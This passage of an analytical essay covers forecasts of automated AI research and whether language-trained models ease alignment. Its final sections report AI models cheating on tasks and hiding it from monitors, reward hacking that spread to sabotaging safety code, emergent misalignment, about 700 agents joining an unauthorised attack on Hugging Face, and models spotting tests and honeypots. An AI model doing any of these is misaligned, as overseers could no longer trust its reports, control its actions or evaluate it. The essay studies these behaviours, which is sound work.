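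This is weak evidence because the sample is small and anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even an unreviewed one, could take part. The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with the companies' disclosures, which indicate that people still choose the goals and lead most of the research. Some respondents may have used the broad meaning of recursive self-improvement, which includes any coding agent that helps build its successor.

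The table compares these results. "HLMI" stands for "high-level machine intelligence," the term AI Impacts uses, and the AI Impacts dates assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Median answer | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | AI Impacts surveys, 2016 / 2022 / 2023 / 2024 | 2061 / 2060 / 2047 / 2042 | In 2023, 10% by 2027 |
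| Every occupation | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* for 2022 / 2023; Portfolio for 2024 | 2164 / 2116 / 2098 | In 2023, 10% by 2037 |
| The AI researcher's job | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2096 to 2140 | Depends on where respondents studied |
| AI vastly better than people at all tasks | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 10% chance | Within two years of HLMI; middle half 1–25% |
| Explosive technological progress | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 20% chance | Within two years of HLMI; middle half 5–50% |
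| AGI, with most of the panel agreeing | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | 2050 | If before 2100 (80% likely); middle half 2039–2065 |
| AGI, with most of the panel agreeing | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 | If before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute, experts / superforecasters, 2026 | 2030 / 2028 | The public said 2037 |
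| Self-improvement with little human help | Playtech, on the Cybernews poll, 2026 | No median given | 48% said now or within two years |

### Why the dates are decades apart

A lot of the difference comes from how AGI is defined. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already existed, five months after the institute's median expert had forecast it for 2050. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which some people think current models do. The institute's definition was more demanding, requiring a system that beats excellent professionals in every desk job at a limited cost.

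Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two separate questions on general AI. The easier one requires a system to pass a Turing test and an exam, solve Winograd schemas and play an old video game. The harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body. Forecasts for the harder question are therefore partly about robotics, although AI research doesn't require physical manipulation. Neither definition matches full automation of AI R&D, which could come years before machines can do every job.

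Survey results also depend on who responds. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably hears from too few people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples from. If company researchers expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, the survey's dates may be later than those of the people closest to the work. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Publishing papers on AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. There is better evidence that superforecasters have that skill, but it comes mostly from questions that resolved within a few years.

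Forecasts also differ in how they treat a deliberate slowdown. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science, but doesn't make clear whether an international agreement to pause AI development would count as one. The institute's AGI question makes no such assumption, so the 20% chance its experts give to no AGI this century can include a pause as well as technical failure.

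Assuming that nobody interferes can make a big difference to a forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 without interference, and that there is a 30% chance governments will delay it beyond that date. Her overall forecast for 2042 is then 35% (70% of 50%). Researchers themselves take the possibility of a slowdown seriously. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

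## Which experts have changed their minds, and why?

A survey median can change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Individuals who publish dated forecasts leave a clearer record, and they often explain why their views changed. In 2023, several well-known scientists changed their views because of how well language models could handle language. A second group did so in 2026, mostly because of how much AI was contributing to AI research.

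### Moved by language models

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. He told MIT Technology Review it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't realised "because they speak very good English".

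He changed his mind because of how well language models seemed to learn. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models then had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He took this as a sign that the models' learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. A trained language model could also pick up a new task from a handful of examples, although critics used to say that neural networks need far more examples than people do.

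Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind even faster. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. It gave a date in 2016. He concluded from such answers that GPT-3 had no idea what it was saying. About a year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought human-level machines were too distant to worry about. Programs that played chess and Go had shaken him a little, and then machines began to translate better, answer difficult questions sensibly, and even write poetry.

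Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. On his blog, he said that such systems pass the Turing test and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. Later that year, he wrote that he was 95% confident superhuman intelligence would arrive in five to 20 years.

All three had changed their minds mainly about capability. They had come to think that people would be able to build a machine smarter than themselves, Good's first premise, much sooner than they had expected. None of them had new evidence for his third premise, that each machine would then build a much better one. A machine's ability to explain a joke, for example, doesn't show that it can design a better machine. Hinton and Bengio have since co-written Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, so they now take that possibility seriously too,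 but the paper's evidence is mostly from 2025 and 2026, after they had changed their minds.

### Jack Clark

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and writes a newsletter on AI research. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), he put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30% by 2027.

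His case rested mostly on public benchmarks. On a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a small training program that runs on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of four times.

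Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but he argued that it may not need to. He wrote that people occasionally come up with a design like the transformer, but the field mostly advances when they make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. A fairly uncreative AI could do that work and still improve itself, though more slowly than an inventive one.

Arun Rao, whose reply appears in akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, objected that automating pieces of AI R&D is different from running the whole process that produces a leading model. He pointed to ProgramBench, where models have to recreate large, complex programs and had not fully completed any of them. akiranin thinks this objection is weak, because models have often gone from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within months, and the best model was already doing most parts of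 most tasks. Rao's stronger objection is that Clark's examples are nearly all engineering tasks with quick, reliable scores, so they show little about the work at the beginning and end of a research project.

In October, Clark came to think that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, the reverse of his earlier view, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). His reasons were the TasteVal benchmark, on which models' experimental judgement had been doubling about every three months, and mathematical results that looked creative to him.

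These results bear directly on his earlier doubt, but TasteVal supports only part of the conclusion. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explains that each model proposed experiments for one of eight ready-made problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the experimental compute, but it did not have to decide which problem was worth studying or train a new model. The fast trend also began only in December 2025, and the estimated doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to five months.

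Clark's October statement is also about when full self-improvement becomes *possible*, while his 60% estimate in May was for a working system. A laboratory might have models capable of this for some time before trusting them with an expensive training run.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI automates coding in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent later that year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding.

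The most likely single year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each later year a little less. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 65% chance that the event happens after 2028. This is why Kokotajlo could say, when the dates later slipped, that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the story.

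In December 2025, the group released a new model with later forecasts. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) gives its central estimates as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence. The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Isshiki stresses that the model allowed for shortages of power, data centres and chips. The group attributed much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the story, and gave his own forecast as "around 2030".

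The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

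On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's previous median for a SAR as about 2030, so his estimate moved about three years earlier in this update.

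### How the group makes its forecasts

The group originally used METR's time horizon to make its forecasts. Its model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters chose a time horizon at which a system would count as an automated coder, then estimated how much effective compute a system would need to reach it. They saw two weaknesses in this method: nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any is, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards.

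In August the forecasters added a method based on coding uplift, which they now prefer. It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If engineers work three times as fast with AI as without it, uplift minus one is 2. One doubling brings that to 4, for an uplift of 5, and the next brings it to 8, for an uplift of 9. The forecasters continue until the uplift is high enough for an automated coder. This avoids choosing a time horizon, but it depends on knowing the present uplift, which people tend to misjudge.

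The November forecast combined several simple extrapolations with the full model:

| Method | Main assumption | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Staff estimates of their own gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The mix of human and AI work at Anthropic keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
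| Uplift per point | Each point on a capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | The software loop accelerates on its own | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | Only simulated futures that match the measured speed-up count | February 2027 |

The methods agree, but they are not independent. Most rely on information about Anthropic: its staff's estimates, its record of who does which tasks, or METR's assessment of its progress. If Anthropic's progress over the past year was unusual, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

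The first method is the most persuasive because it doesn't need a feedback loop. It assumes only that the recent pace holds and that AI's research taste rises with it. therandomarchivist reports that this method gives a 65% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. Its weakness is how it measures research taste, since a benchmark like TasteVal covers only part of that skill.

### The 4% forecast

The full model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then checked how many of the simulated futures in their August forecast had a speed-up that large by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of the futures did.

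A speed-up of this kind is much harder to achieve than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's productivity, and in the model it usually happened only when AI was close to automating coding completely. The group estimated that the measured speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario it had called too fast less than a year earlier.

To revise the forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the measurement. Their median SAR date was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution had been growing faster than that in the typical remaining future.

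The filtered model probably predicts progress that is too fast. In its typical future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations in July, where experts rejected both of the agents' papers, or with the researchers at OpenAI who credited people with all the central pre-training ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Filtering also can't correct a mistake in the model's structure, because it changes only the settings.

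A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance could also be a measurement error. Suppose a forecaster fully trusts the model and thinks METR would report a speed-up like this 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true figure were smaller. Out of 1,000 such cases, 40 would have a real speed-up, and METR would report 32 of those along with 96 false ones. The forecaster should then put the chance that the speed-up is real at 25%.

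Lifland and colleagues moved much further than that, so they must either trust METR more than in this example or trust their own model less. Trusting their model less is reasonable, since it was less than a year old. They looked for the mistake in it but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Until they find the mistake, it's hard to know how much a corrected model would change the forecast.

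### Christiano, Patel and Greenblatt

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible, and now leads the Alignment Research Center. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

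Christiano gave two recent reasons: how well AI now does on research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and METR's report. He added that even before these, AI had progressed much faster than he expected. Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano could have described much the same scenario in 2016, apart from the timing.

His number is a judgement, not the output of a model. In a lecture that month, published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that any figure for the risk of an AI takeover is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion", and the same must apply to his one in three.

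The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was for a long time a well-informed doubter. In 2025 he argued that language models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job while doing it, and guessed that AI would not learn on the job as well as people do until about 2032. He was still making this argument in February 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. By November he was predicting that by 2030 AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026). An AI that good would presumably have to learn on the job or have some substitute for it, so he seems to have moved his date forward by at least two years. His forecast still allows much more time than Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year.

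Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, changed his forecast earlier in the year and by a smaller amount. In November 2025, he said in Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected Anthropic's forecast to be "clearly falsified" by the middle of 2027. In 2026, after agents began completing very large coding tasks, he raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In August he told Patel that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's finding was well above his range too.

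### People who haven't moved, or not far

Yann LeCun still thinks language models are a dead end and has started his own laboratory to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He could still be right if AI research were rapidly automated, as long as the resulting systems stayed narrow. akiranin similarly suggests that recursive self-improvement could come before general intelligence because it requires only skill at AI research. But if a SAR built from language models arrived in 2027 and then designed generally intelligent machines, language models would have been a route to human-level AI.

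Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" in a post quoted by The Independent. The group's retreat from its forecast that December seemed to support him. In its November revision, though, the group estimated that AI's contribution to progress is now ahead of the story's schedule, which makes the whole story harder to dismiss as science fiction. This doesn't prove Marcus wrong, because the fastest part of the story has yet to happen.

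Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, has changed his mind more clearly about AI coding tools than about when AGI will arrive. In October 2025 he said AGI was about a decade away. By December, after trying the newest coding agents, he was describing a "magnitude 9 earthquake" in his profession (quoted by Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*). He then built autoresearch, a program that has a language model work unattended overnight to improve a small model's training code. These views are compatible because a leading model that can improve a small one is still far from designing its own successor.

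Ramez Naam has the best data of the sceptics. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do alone by a factor of more than 100. In the story, AI can by now handle tasks that take people months, while OpenAI's and Google's figures are in minutes. Yet Lifland and colleagues think progress is faster than in the story. Both can be right, because Naam measures what agents do reliably without help, while METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and agents work together. Lifland's group is forecasting a SAR, which has to work without people, so Naam's measure is closer to that milestone.

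If growth is exponential, a 100-fold gap would also close in fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts the arithmetic but finds that the gap is widening. Both sides should therefore watch whether agents' success on real assignments starts to catch up over the next year.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who expects rapid progress and fears it, also thinks the November revisions went too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little below 50%. He suggests that METR's findings should have been expected, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying publicly. He thinks many of those who revised their views in November were responding to months of evidence they should have taken into account earlier.

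### What the shifts are worth as evidence

The 2026 shifts amount to perhaps two or three independent pieces of evidence, because the experts' reasons overlap. Most of those who changed their minds in November were responding to the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single reason for their change, and Christiano named it as one of two. Clark's shift is more independent, because he changed his mind in October, before the report was published. But he and Christiano both cite progress in mathematics, and Clark had already used METR's time horizons in May.

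The most important evidence is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted much of the data behind METR's conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried, has called for far more and better evidence. An expert who changed a forecast because of the report is mostly trusting METR's judgement, so the new forecast adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

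The people involved also have close personal ties. Mother Jones points out that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. One of the report's authors turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. These connections don't show that anyone was dishonest, but they make people in the group more likely to find the same arguments convincing and less likely to hear a good objection early.

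Financial interest matters most in Clark's case, because Anthropic benefits when investors believe its products will soon build their own successors. In June he told Axios (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026) that progress would speed up in the coming years. His May essay is still useful, because anyone can check the public results he cites. LeCun has a stake in the opposite conclusion, since his laboratory is pursuing a different technology. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, and is calling for a slowdown that would cost OpenAI money.

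The AI Futures Project's forecasts have reversed direction, which isn't a fault in itself, since a forecaster who only ever moved one way should have moved further the first time. But Kokotajlo went from "around 2030" to 2027 within a year, and the group has used several milestones and methods along the way. If a year's news can move a careful forecaster's date by about three years, next year's news could do the same, so 2027 isn't settled.

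Forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Christiano, Greenblatt and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less progress than occurred. But *AI 2027* predicted that agents would handle far longer tasks at work than they now do, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's prediction "clearly wrong". Forecasters have more often underestimated how quickly AI would master tasks with clear scores and overestimated how quickly it would take over whole jobs, and full automation of AI R&D depends on both.

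Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that the forecasters should lose some, but not all, of their credibility if 2027 passes without a SAR, though critics will say they have been discredited. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 65% chance and another gives it 10%. A year without a SAR would favour the second by 90 to 35, or about 2.6 to 1, while the arrival of one would favour the first by 6.5 to 1. If the companies deliberately slow down, the year can't show which forecaster was right, because the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that they don't.

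## Do systems trained on language make alignment easier?

Most forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development within a few years expect language models to do it. Unlike the machines that early writers on AI safety worried about, these models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers think this helps with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

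The older worry about alignment combined the problem of conveying to a machine what people want, which researchers call value specification, with the problem of getting the machine to act on it. Language models have made value specification much easier than many people expected. There is far less evidence that a powerful system will act on what people want.

### The burning building

Yudkowsky used a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) to illustrate the problem of specifying values. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You can't reach her, but you own a device that can bring about any outcome you can describe to it. It doesn't take instructions in English, so you identify your mother from a photo and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air.

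If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck instead. You could add more conditions, but you can't list in advance everything you care about, such as whether she gets burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether the family dog dies. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He accepted that a finite description could capture all of a person's judgements, but thought it would be very long.

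In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. To prevent this by writing a better goal, a programmer would have to define something like happiness in terms a computer can process. Bostrom also considered letting the machine learn what people value. He worried that it would at first be too simple to understand human values well enough to adopt them, and that by the time it could, it might also be clever enough to stop anyone from changing its goals.

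How serious this problem is depends on when machines learn to understand people. Language models acquired a good working command of language while developers could still retrain them at will. If understanding language had required general intelligence, as many researchers believed, that understanding would probably have come too late to help.

### Asking GPT what is good

If you ask a language model how to get someone out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire service, and nobody had to write a rule to stop it from suggesting an explosion. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued from this kind of behaviour in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He took value specification to mean producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. A machine that understands people isn't enough, because it might lie about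 what it knows or stay silent. But GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked, and Barnett thought they were close to an average person's. He expected that developers could use one of its successors as the function.

Barnett was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose staff have long argued that alignment is extremely difficult. He thought they should become somewhat more optimistic, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

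In a summary that Barnett accepted, a commenter on his post wrote that human values are complicated, so a machine is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but a programmer can now refer to them with a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. One reply was that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

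A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people around 2015 imagined that a general AI would take a slightly wrong goal and pursue it to extremes. Language models, however, usually do what the user meant.

Systems trained on language don't always make alignment easier. In 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a task, METR asked it ten times whether its approach fitted what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. The model could judge its conduct correctly, but this ability had not prevented it from cheating.

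### Leike's reasons for optimism

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had made a broader case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A few years earlier, the most likely route to general AI seemed to be agents trained from scratch to win games. Such agents would know very little about people, so developers would have to teach them what people value and also get them to pursue it. Leike argued that language models already contain much of that knowledge, don't start out pursuing goals of their own, and change their behaviour easily with further training. OpenAI had found, for example, that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

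He also argued that judging work is easier than producing it, and repeated this in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If he is right, people can train a model to do things they couldn't do themselves. This is part of why he hopes to automate alignment research. The claim clearly holds for a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, but it is weaker for a research report that leaves out failed runs.

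Leike's point about knowledge concerns value specification, and it has held up well. His point about training concerns whether models will act on what they know, and it gives less reason for optimism. If a little training can easily make a model behave better, it may also make it behave worse.

### Was knowing ever the hard part?

Yudkowsky and two of his MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, replied that Barnett had missed their point. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, getting something into a machine's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the machine's preferences isn't. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons. In May 2024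 he added a note to his story about the burning building, saying the story was about how complex a machine's goals must be, not what a machine can understand.

Their earlier writing supports much of this. Barnett himself quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda, which warned that a system clever enough to work out its designers' goals would not necessarily pursue them. MIRI's researchers pointed out that people understand what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraception anyway. Bostrom's book describes a machine that may realise its programmers meant something else but still pursues the goal they wrote. In an older online debate, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant said that, in Yudkowsky's view, the AI would understand that its programmers had made a mistake but wouldn't care.

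But MIRI's staff also expected specification to be difficult. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about.

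They also expected machines to master language late. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett suspects that specification looked harder to them because they expected a machine that understood English to arrive too late to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

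The three never thought knowing human values would be enough, but Barnett is right that one obstacle they expected has turned out to be smaller. His evidence doesn't remove that obstacle completely. Soares replied that answering everyday moral questions well is different from identifying a goal that remains good when a very powerful system pursues it as hard as it can.

A model whose ratings of plans are accurate enough for ordinary requests may still be a poor target for a powerful optimiser. Suppose the model rates one plan in a thousand wrongly. A person who asks about a plan she already has in mind will rarely be misled. But a system that searches a million plans for the one with the highest rating will come across about a thousand wrongly rated ones, and the one it picks may well be a bad plan that the model rated far too highly.

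### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

A machine can learn more about human values without acquiring better goals, and one of Bensinger's arguments helps explain why. If a machine has false beliefs about a subject such as chemistry, its poor predictions provide feedback that corrects them, but no similar feedback corrects its goals.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers can do the correcting, by rewarding good conduct as consistently as they reward correct answers. Bensinger answered with a hypothetical machine trained to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The machine could end up with an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, but also believe that producing diamonds is currently the best way to achieve that goal. It would then earn the same rewards as a machine with the intended goal, so training would not favour one over the other.

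This shows that a machine could behave well in training without having the right goal, but not that training is likely to produce the wrong one. 1a3orn replied that developers control the training process and can reward fine-grained moral distinctions as well as crude ones.

Better knowledge makes every goal easier to describe, including bad ones, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Another participant in the same discussion argued that the important factor is a goal's complexity relative to what the model has already learned. Suppose that, after training on a lot of text, a model needs 20 more bits of information to pick out "do what these people intend" and 15 to pick out "do whatever gets a high rating". Both are tiny compared with a complete written description of human morality. But if each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging from training, the model is 32 times as likely to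 pursue high ratings (2⁵ = 32). Nobody knows the real numbers, and the intended goal could be the one that needs fewer bits.

### Reasoning that people can read

Language models may also help with alignment because they do some of their reasoning in words. Yudkowsky considers the success of deep learning very bad news for alignment, because nobody can easily tell what a neural network is doing. But he considers language models slightly good news, since developers might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of how a machine thinks.

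Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning can reveal things that the final answer doesn't. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it could see just the actions.

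However, a chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model's answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. A chain of thought that shows misbehavior is therefore much stronger evidence of misbehavior than a clean one is of good behavior.

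In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and non-profits called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". They were hopeful mainly because a model may need to write out its steps on hard problems, since it can't hold them all internally. If so, the most dangerous plans would be among the easiest to spot, because they would take a lot of reasoning. METR found some support for this when it tested whether agents could work on a second task without a monitor noticing. Harder second tasks were easier to detect.

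The opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning is fragile because it depends on how companies build them. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it could push a model's reasoning towards shorthand that people can't follow. Developers could also train models to write reasoning that looks good. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing about cheating made it write about cheating less, but it kept cheating. Models with new designs might reason mostly in numbers instead of words.

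METR has also measured how well models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily disguise it. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, four models averaged 2.9% on unfamiliar tasks, and 8.8% after a small amount of extra training. The second score is still low, but the increase shows that this safeguard can weaken without anyone intending it. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest models had become harder to monitor.

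When people can read a model's reasoning, they have a better chance of noticing bad goals while they can still retrain the model or take it out of use. Readable reasoning doesn't improve the goals themselves, and a company can lose this advantage even if its models stay just as good at understanding what people want.

### Models that know better

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can understand human values and still act against them. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

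The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with requests in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. The hostile model almost certainly still contained what GPT-4o had learned about human values, but that knowledge no longer guided its answers in the same way.

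This result is worrying because the training examples were so narrow, but OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore an affected model's behaviour. The ease of training that encouraged Leike therefore makes it easy to worsen a model's behaviour as well as improve it. A similar problem can arise without anyone choosing bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misbehaviour.

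In a more serious, real case in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

Testing may not reveal such problems in advance if models can recognise the tests. In a November 2026 study for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often notice that an environment looks fake, or that a task is a honeypot (a planted opportunity to misbehave).

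This is narrower than being able to tell tests from real use, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. But it makes good test results less reassuring, as do the signs of test recognition that OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much the language evidence shows

Everyday use provides some evidence about whether language models act on what they know, because people give them an enormous number of requests and the models usually try to carry them out as intended. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned", despite some problems. The researcher David Dalrymple also finds them more aligned than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

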